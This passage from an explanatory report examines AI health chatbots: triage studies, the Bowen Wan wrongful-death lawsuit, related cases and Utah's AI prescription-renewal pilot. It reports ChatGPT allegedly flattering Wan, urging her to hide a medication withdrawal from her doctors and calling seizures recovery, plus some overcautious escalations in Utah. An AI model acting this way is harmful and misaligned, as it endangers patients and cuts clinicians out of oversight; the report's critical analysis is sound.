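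A more serious problem for developers is that the simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the next step, the human participants did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. A model told to describe the symptoms on a page probably reports them more completely than a person does, and it doesn't have a person's habits, such as asking only whether stress could be the cause.

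### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it rated too low

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage, or how it judges the urgency of a patient's need for care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that they gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 960 answers. The researchers typed in the cases themselves, so the test did not involve the product's users.

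ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies (33 of 64 answers), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Those answers covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), it made no errors, which brings the under-triage rate across both sets to 17%. The errors were in cases where the patient was still talking normally but likely to get worse, so the 52% does not apply to emergencies in general.

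It also erred in the other direction, recommending a doctor in 65% of answers about patients who could safely have stayed at home. The service can display a crisis message when a user mentions suicide. In one scenario, where the person had a method in mind, the message appeared all 16 times when the case described only symptoms, but never in the 16 versions that also included laboratory results and vital signs, which have no bearing on that risk.

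An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to the NPR report *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (KIOS). OpenAI also says the service "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The spokesperson's objection has some force, because the researchers' prompt required the chatbot to reply with one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to answer even if it would normally have asked a question first.

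Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much this mattered by giving the 60 cases to six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. The format changed the result a great deal on the four versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases that they used.

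| How the researchers asked | Under-triage of the emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Case in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Case in a patient's words, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |

The score therefore got worse under more natural conditions, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. But every prose answer that counted as an error still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many were more urgent than that category implies. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the person could not check. A physician on the team reviewed two of these answers in an audit sample and rated both as safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed the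 emergency department, so some of the 52% may reflect disagreement between doctors.

About 60% of the prose answers were conditional in this way. A doctor may find a conditional plan sensible, but it leaves the patient to take a reading, interpret it and act on it. In one *CARE-Bench* example, a chatbot answered a vague question about dizziness with a single message containing home-care advice, warnings about when to seek urgent care and a request for more information. The Oxford participants already had trouble choosing among two or three named conditions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask its questions and receive scripted answers. This would test the models more fairly, but it still would not show what real patients do with the advice.

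### Has the gap narrowed?

Critics of the Oxford trial usually object that the patients were invented and the models are out of date. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A person in pain knows where it hurts without having to read it, and has more reason to keep asking. But real patients may also be frightened, and they have no written account that includes the crucial symptom. It is hard to say whether the gap would be larger or smaller with real patients.

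OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. It told the newspaper that current models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own figures. Asking more follow-up questions addresses one of the failures in the trial, but it would do less about the larger failure, which came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

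No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial in which members of the public use models from 2026. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested gave an acceptable answer to 82% of the Mount Sinai cases, but many of those cases allowed two answers, so the figure cannot be compared with the 56.3% in Oxford. The August 2026 study of skin conditions involved the public, and its results suggest that laypeople still struggle to tell good suggestions from bad. The gap between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help could even widen if only the models improve. Apple has started a study of how people use a health chatbot on their phones, described in WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study*. Apple plans to assess trust, understanding and helpfulness, mostly through users' own ratings, which in the Oxford trial were a poor guide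 to how well users had done.

### Compared with what?

Wachter encourages patients to use chatbots. He told NPR that the advice is much better than nothing and "better than what you would get from your second cousin". His argument is serious because one in five people who use AI for health told KFF that the cost of care or difficulty getting it was a major reason. The Oxford trial cannot show whether a chatbot is better than nothing, since it had no group that went without help. But people who used a chatbot did no better than those who used other sources they had at home, and most people with access to ChatGPT can also use the NHS website.

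Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, advises against using chatbots to decide whether something is an emergency. He recommends using them just before or after an appointment, to prepare questions or understand what the doctor said. A patient who uses a chatbot this way can still leave out an important symptom, but will soon talk to someone who knows to ask about it.

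## The Bowen Wan case: a medication plan made with a chatbot

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, used ChatGPT to prepare messages to her doctors and understand their replies, much as Rodman recommends. According to her chat logs, she also used it to plan how to stop an anti-seizure drug without her doctors' knowledge. She died in February 2026, aged 31. On 27 October her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. No court has ruled on their claims.

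Public knowledge of the case comes mainly from the parents' complaint and the chat logs. The 98-page complaint gives one side's account. The logs contain more than 270,000 messages from February 2023 to February 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026). Teddy Rosenbluth described them in a New York Times story, which also appeared as The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The New York Times is more independent than the family's lawyers, although it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The complaint and the story both quote a tiny fraction of the messages, and many of the quotations are translations because Wan wrote at least some of the messages in Chinese.

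### Three years of messages

One drug controlled Wan's epilepsy for more than a decade. Then it stopped working, and she sometimes had more than one seizure a day. She went on disability leave from Amazon in 2021 and rarely left her apartment. Her parents in China were the only people she felt able to talk to about her illness, according to the Indian Express's *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*, another reprint of the Times story.

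She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for relationship advice and for help with insurance and disability benefits. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, told the chatbot that she had begun to see it as a friend, and called her parents less often. According to the complaint, the September total was 10,761 messages, or about 360 a day.

She gradually moved on to medical decisions. In May 2025 she asked ChatGPT whether a new antidepressant would impair her coding, and it said she could ask her doctor about switching. She asked it which drug would be best and used it to help write the request. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos of the University of Washington, agreed to the switch but questioned the dose she wanted because he thought it was too low to help. He didn't know that ChatGPT had helped write the message.

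When Wan showed ChatGPT Poolos's reply, it suggested that he could prescribe what he thought right and she could take less. She asked whether they could do this without telling him. "Yes, you can absolutely do that," it answered, and said that some doctors tacitly permitted it. Several medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard ChatGPT's term for this practice and would not advise doing it. Months before the epilepsy drug came up, Poolos had noticed something odd, and ChatGPT had helped Wan get around his objection.

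### The job search and the plan

In November 2025 Amazon told Wan it was eliminating her job. To stay in the United States she needed a new one by mid-February, and getting one meant long technical tests and interviews in English. By then a newer drug, lamotrigine, had reduced her seizures to a few a month, but she believed it slowed her thinking and speech. Anti-seizure drugs can have these effects, and her concern was reasonable to raise with a neurologist.

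In January 2026 she raised it with ChatGPT instead, proposing a modest reduction. The chatbot called the idea reasonable and achievable. When she asked how much lower she could go and how fast, it drew up new schedules and forecast how her English would improve. At first it suggested consulting a physician, but within hours, the Times reported, it was praising her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription". When she said she distrusted her doctors, it told her that their recommendations often came from "risk aversion".

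The complaint alleges that these exchanges produced a day-by-day plan for stopping lamotrigine, which no doctor had approved. According to NewsX, the complaint also alleges that the end date kept moving earlier and that ChatGPT told her before an appointment, "Do not mention Lam reduction plan".

The accounts differ on what ChatGPT called a "solid avoidance strategy". The Times says it was hiding the plan from her primary care provider. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, which summarises the complaint, says ChatGPT used almost the same phrase about her refusal of a blood test. These may be two messages or two translations of the same message. The test could have shown a doctor that the level of the drug was falling.

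### Symptoms explained as progress

Within days of starting the reduction, Wan had trouble understanding what she was reading. The next day she was using her computer on the couch, then found herself in bed with no idea how she had decided to go there. She had experienced seizures like this before. According to the logs, ChatGPT's replies described her brain as returning to its own rhythm and the gap in her memory as a "low-power mode" before sleep. She later reported an "otherworldly" sensation, which can be a symptom of a temporal lobe seizure. ChatGPT's response was that coming off the drug was letting her think about time, death and identity.

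In early February she was arguing with her father on the phone about the reduction when she fell silent for more than two minutes. He had already told her to listen to her doctor. The next day she asked ChatGPT whether to slow down, and suggested that the episode might not have been serious. Its reply was that she didn't need to worry too much about her health.

The complaint says that she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking on 9 February, and that ChatGPT still encouraged her to continue. Near the end she asked whether she should take the drug again. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, citing the Times, reports that ChatGPT told her to stay off it. Her last message, on 11 February, was about pain in her head, and the complaint says ChatGPT replied that the pain was "not dangerous".

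The Times counted at least 158 occasions on which Wan expressed concern about the reduction. ChatGPT sometimes told her to consult a professional or trust her doctors, but in many of these exchanges, including some about dangerous symptoms, it did not. Wan noticed the symptoms, recognised some of them from earlier seizures and asked about them repeatedly, but she took most of her doubts to ChatGPT, which had written the plan. Her father, who was thousands of miles away, objected as soon as he heard about the reduction. Her doctors could have explained the danger, but they apparently never knew she was reducing her medication.

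### What the medical examiner found

The King County Medical Examiner estimated that Wan died on 12 February and gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, or SUDEP. Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and an examination finds no other cause, such as injury or drowning. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* reports that a test after death found lamotrigine at about one-fifth of the minimum therapeutic level.

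The low drug level is consistent with the logs, and stopping a drug that controls seizures makes seizures more likely. Frequent convulsive seizures are the main known risk factor for SUDEP, which kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, according to a 2017 guideline from two American neurology societies. Stopping the drug therefore plausibly contributed to her death. But Wan was still having seizures while she took it, and she lived alone, which also raises the risk because nobody is there to help after a seizure at night. The findings cannot show that she would have survived on her usual dose.

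They also can't show what she would have done without ChatGPT. Her father knew she had changed her medicines before because of side effects, so she might have cut down anyway. Her questions in February are stronger evidence that the chatbot made a difference. She was asking whether to slow down or go back on the drug, and a different answer might have changed what she did that day.

### What a protocol for withdrawal contains

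A dated schedule supplies only the dosing steps of a clinical protocol, though it can look like a complete one. A protocol for withdrawing a drug also needs an indication (a medical reason to think this patient can do without the drug), monitoring, rules for when to stop the withdrawal, and a person responsible for it.

| | Supervised withdrawal | Wan's plan, as reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
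| Indication | Usually a long period without seizures, weighed against side effects | Wan was still having seizures and wanted to speak better in interviews |
| Monitoring | A doctor checks how the patient responds as the dose falls over months | Wan described symptoms to ChatGPT, which allegedly praised her for refusing a blood test |
| Stopping rule | A seizure leads to a prompt review and usually halts the reduction | ChatGPT treated possible seizures as signs of recovery |
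| Responsible person | A prescriber who knows the patient's history | None; ChatGPT allegedly advised her to hide the plan |

The first row alone would probably have ruled out stopping the drug. In a British trial published by the Medical Research Council in 1991, 1,013 people who had gone at least two years without a seizure either stayed on treatment or withdrew from it slowly. Two years later, 78% of those who stayed on treatment were still free of seizures, compared with 59% of those assigned to withdraw. Withdrawal nearly doubled the share who relapsed, even among these well-chosen patients, and Wan would not have qualified for the trial. Poolos told the Times that he would not have considered withdrawing the drug given her history, and that it would have been "malpractice" to tell her to stop a treatment that was working.

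The plan was hard to correct once it had begun because it had no stopping rule. An insulin controller cuts the dose when it forecasts that blood sugar will fall too low, and a fixed limit applies whatever the user hopes for. In Wan's case, clearer speech would have counted as success, but so did confusion, which was taken as a sign that her brain was adjusting. A rule written beforehand, such as calling the epilepsy clinic after any loss of awareness, would have applied within the first days.

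Reversing the plan also required a clinician. After a long enough break from lamotrigine, doctors restart it at a low dose because resuming the full dose raises the risk of a severe rash. The safe answer would have been for ChatGPT to tell Wan to contact her doctors or emergency services at once, although simply agreeing that she should take her tablets again would have been better than telling her to stay off them.

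### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a person's views, and that they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

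The model Wan used, GPT-4o, had a known problem of this kind. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 after complaints that it was too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. The withdrawal came months before Wan asked about lamotrigine, so that update cannot explain what she was told.

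In medicine, sycophancy can override facts that a model has learned. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write messages based on false premises. One request was to tell people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol had new side effects, although Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The GPT models complied every time. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the relevant facts, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason, but a worried patient is unlikely to add those instructions.

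The weight-of-advice formula shows how automation bias, a fault in how a person uses a system, combines with sycophancy, a fault in the system's output. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that a plan is safe, and a model's answer would be 10% if she asked neutrally. If she gives its advice a weight of 0.5, she ends at 40% and may well drop the plan. If the model instead shifts its answer 80% of the way towards hers, to 58%, she ends at 64%. Her estimate has hardly changed, but she now believes that a second opinion supports it.

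This complicates the advice to decide before consulting an AI. A sycophantic model can echo a decision the user states, much as the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial repeated physicians' own diagnoses. Asking without revealing the decision is safer. Wan's reported questions usually revealed what she hoped to hear.

Sycophancy explains the start of the case better than the end. Wan proposed the first reduction and suggested not telling her doctor, and ChatGPT endorsed both. But when she asked about going back on the drug, ChatGPT defended the plan, whereas a model that merely agreed with her latest message might have said yes. ChatGPT may have been agreeing with the goal she had stated many times before, or with its own earlier answers. By then Wan was also trusting an automated output over symptoms she recognised, which is closer to automation bias.

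### What long conversations do to a model

A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, or as much of it as the software supplies, including its own earlier approvals. A plan it has endorsed fifty times can therefore look like settled fact. In August 2025, responding to a lawsuit about a teenager's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions" (quoted in The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*).

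Experiments have also found that models can become less accurate over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. Those tasks were not medical, but Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on medical exam questions in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*. After a model answered, they sent follow-up messages that challenged the answer or added misleading context. In the worst case, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 91.2% to 13.5%. Misleading context often reduced accuracy more than a direct suggestion that the answer was wrong.

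The researchers designed some of these conversations to mislead, and they lasted a handful of messages, whereas Wan's lasted three years. Most tests of chatbots' health advice are also short. The conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, average fewer than three turns, and the 2026 Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health used one message for each case. Good results on such tests are weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond to a lonely user with a deadline after a thousand messages.

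Her logs would allow a better test. Researchers could give current models the messages in which she described possible seizures, once alone and once with the preceding weeks of conversation, and ask neurologists to rate the replies without knowing which version the model had seen. Any difference in the ratings would show the effect of the earlier conversation. Repeating the test with the messages translated into English could also check the complaint's claim that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse because Wan wrote in Chinese.

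### OpenAI's response and the family's argument

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and removed it from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after Wan's estimated date of death. Pusateri said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing context and giving clear next steps, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical care".

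The newer models may well be better, but that is the company's own claim, and none of the reporting includes an independent test of the models on a conversation like Wan's. Sycophancy has also persisted since GPT-4o. Engadget reports that OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 in October 2026 to reduce flattery and did not claim to have eliminated it.

The family argues that OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o despite knowing of a safer model. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* says they cite an October 2025 company report, which found that GPT-5 handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely. That report is more relevant to Wan's attachment to the chatbot than to its advice about drugs. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them wanted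 it back. They probably liked it partly for the agreeable manner that made it risky.

The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint says that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The family's lawyers conclude that OpenAI could have prohibited advice on prescriptions just as strictly.

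A ban that broad might stop ChatGPT from telling someone that quitting an epilepsy drug suddenly is dangerous. A narrower rule would forbid it to write a schedule for stopping a prescription drug unless the prescriber has agreed to the schedule. The rule would also require ChatGPT to treat a possible seizure as urgent, however the user describes it. Users could still lie about what their doctor had agreed to, but Wan reportedly told ChatGPT that her doctors did not know. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to adopt such a rule is for the court to decide.

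### A missed blood clot and a salt substitute

Scott Winters, a Florida man, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that advice from the same model delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) that nearly killed him in 2025. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* says that, according to the suit, ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but later dropped that advice, suggested specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) opens with a message reassuring him that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" was protecting his future. Immobility is a risk factor for blood clots, so if he followed this advice, it may have contributed to the clot as well as delaying his treatment.

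The sequence closely resembles Wan's: early caution gives way to reassurance and distrust of outsiders. The resemblance may reflect how GPT-4o behaved in long conversations, but the Social Media Victims Law Center represents the plaintiffs in both cases, and lawyers choose which clients and messages to put forward. Pusateri's reply to Winters was firmer than his reply to the Wan family. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* quotes him as saying that "ChatGPT is not a doctor", and reports that he thinks it is misguided to blame chatbots alone for such mishaps.

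In August 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, doctors at the University of Washington, published a third case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

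The three doctors could not see the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they do not know what he asked or whether it warned him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer noted that context mattered but contained no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, and the man may have applied an answer about chemistry to his food. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the doctors' result shows only that he could have received such a reply.

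They suggest that doctors consider AI when asking where patients get their health information. Poolos knew his patients used chatbots, because they often sent him pages of notes in recognisable bullet points. He told the Times he had never considered that a chatbot might make a patient doubt his expertise or intentions.

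## Utah's pilot: an AI system that renews prescriptions

People who take a drug for years need a clinician to renew the prescription periodically, and often nothing has changed since the last renewal. In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York start-up, can authorise some of these renewals. Like ChatGPT in Bowen Wan's case, it questions patients about their medicines in a written conversation, but it can only continue a treatment that a clinician chose. The state requires doctors to check all of its decisions at first, and a small sample later.

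### What the state waived

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend state rules for companies testing AI products. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the company and two state officials signed it in October 2025. The service began in December, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, and the state announced it in January 2026.

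The state's licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed the telehealth law so that the AI can meet the duty to take a patient's history by following an agreed procedure, and need not give the patient a medical record. The division agreed not to discipline the clinician named on a renewal for relying on the AI, as long as that clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Each prescription names a clinician, but in the later phases that clinician might not see it before the patient takes the drug.

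The waiver covers only state discipline. Patients can still sue, privacy law still applies, and Doctronic must protect the two state bodies from any claims. The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. The first term ran for 12 months, to 24 October 2026, and Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 more months.

### From a photograph to the pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company, then uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the image, checks the name, and then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records from most pharmacies. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a Utah-licensed physician.

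Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, new symptoms or allergies or takes other medicines. It also asks about recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to Doctronic's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at first, but its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* now lists the service as free in Utah.

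The procedure has no step for telling the doctor who first prescribed the drug about the renewal. A doctor who planned to order a blood test when the patient next requested a renewal might not notice that the request never came.

The agreement's drug list has 192 entries, from antihistamines to blood thinners and antidepressants. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The list includes the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib, although Becker's Hospital Review reports that it excludes pain management drugs. It also includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, even though the state promises on its web page that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances".

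### Three phases of review

Accounts of the pilot differ on how many decisions doctors must check before the AI acts alone. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement specifies the first 250 patients in total, and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports the same.

| | Patients | Share a physician reviews | Timing of the review |
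|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Phase Two | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| Phase Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% | Afterwards, monthly |

The difference is large. The list has nine drug classes, so a rule of 250 per class would mean checking 2,250 prescriptions. With 250 patients in total, each drug would come up only once or twice if requests were spread evenly and each patient renewed one drug. The five blood thinners and anti-clotting drugs would together account for six or seven patients. Doctors could therefore finish Phase One after checking hundreds of blood pressure renewals and almost none for the drugs most likely to hurt someone.

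The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach to advance. None of the listed measures is a health outcome. Phase Three adds a patient satisfaction score and the time each renewal takes.

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch came from 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Its AI and the clinicians chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, whereas the danger in a renewal is a change the patient hasn't noticed, such as failing kidneys.

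### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. These rates give the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

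| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 (found it overly cautious) |

The AI and the physician agreed on about 85% of all requests. When they disagreed, the AI was usually more cautious, which the state welcomed. But the AI also approved 65 renewals that a physician would have held back. These matter more for safety, because in Phase Three most such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

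A second physician reviewed those disputed renewals and usually supported the AI's decision. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians supported the renewal in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the AI's score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If second opinions overturned two-thirds of the first physicians' objections, they might have overturned some approvals too. Even at 97%, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would be renewals that neither physician supported.

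Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase One was still under way, so the sample included at most 250 patients if the state kept to the agreement, and some of them renewed several drugs. With 250 cases, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and given sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%.

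The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, which gave them a reason to be generous. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not tell if it had failed to ask about something important. A physician who approved every recommendation unread would agree with the AI 100% of the time, so agreement doesn't show that the reviews were careful. Given how often doctors accepted wrong advice in the planted-error experiments, the state could slip a few unsafe test cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

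The data on agreement also do not show health outcomes, such as whether patients missed fewer doses or had a bleed or a fall. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, when doctors will be checking least. A fairer test would randomly offer the service to some patients whose prescriptions are about to lapse and compare their gaps in treatment and hospital visits with those of similar patients who use their usual clinic.

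About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in Phase One. The state had started an independent review of the data, but no results from the review seem to have appeared. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the publication that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might spare some patients a needless delay, but the Phase One results would then come from an older, more cautious version.

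### What a clean record can rule out

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. Doctronic rated the system's disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

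If Phase One ends with no serious event among its 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when nothing has happened in *n* cases. It works because, if each patient has a chance *p* of a serious event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.2%. At that rate, there would be 1,200 serious events among 100,000 patients. Nobody has reason to think the true rate is that high, but 250 patients are too few to rule it out.

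In Phase One a physician could also stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so a record without serious events would reflect both the AI's and the physician's decisions. Phase Two would be the first test of the AI acting alone. Even if none of its 1,000 patients had a serious event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 patients without an event. It would also need to learn of every event, and a patient who collapses at home may not connect the collapse with a renewal two months earlier.

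### What a 10% sample catches

Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. Suppose that in Phase Three the AI wrongly renews 1 prescription in 1,000 and physicians check 10% at random. They will see an average of one error for every 10,000 renewals, or one for every 20,000 if they check only 5%, the lower limit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, they would have to check about 3,000 renewals, which would take 30,000 renewals at the 10% rate. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If automation bias makes them miss half, the number of renewals needed doubles in each case.

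A monthly review may also come too late for the patient concerned, who could have taken most of a 30-day supply by then. It is mainly useful for finding common faults. If a software update caused errors in 5% of renewals, a sample of 100 would probably contain about five errors.

Checking the same share of renewals for every drug wastes much of the physicians' effort. They could catch more of the dangerous errors in the same time by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and only a few for hay fever tablets. The agreement requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but a physician has already seen those, and the errors most likely to go unnoticed are renewals the system wrongly approved without escalating them.

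### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

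The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They said the Board's role was advisory and suggested that its members had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

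The state had a good reason not to suspend Phase One, since a physician was reviewing each renewal. But its reply mostly left unanswered the Board's main objection, which was to renewals without a clinician, which the pilot is meant to lead to. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, focused more narrowly on such renewals. In a letter to the Board's chair, it urged opposition to them until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe, effective and equitable. Its proposal would let the pilot continue with physicians in charge of each decision, and Doctronic's own data would not be enough to meet its standard.

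Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to decide whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI asks about new symptoms, but a patient who doesn't connect a rash to the drug may answer no, and nobody is there to see it.

The Board's description of ordinary care is somewhat idealised, however. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 that a covering clinician often approves a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. The AI may well ask more questions than a hurried doctor would, but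 that does not support Oskowitz's claim, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that it is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

### The case for easier renewals

Utah officials defend the pilot mainly as a way to improve access. They cite an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. They also cite estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. If he is right, most of those deaths have other causes, such as patients deciding not to take a drug, and the pilot cannot prevent them.

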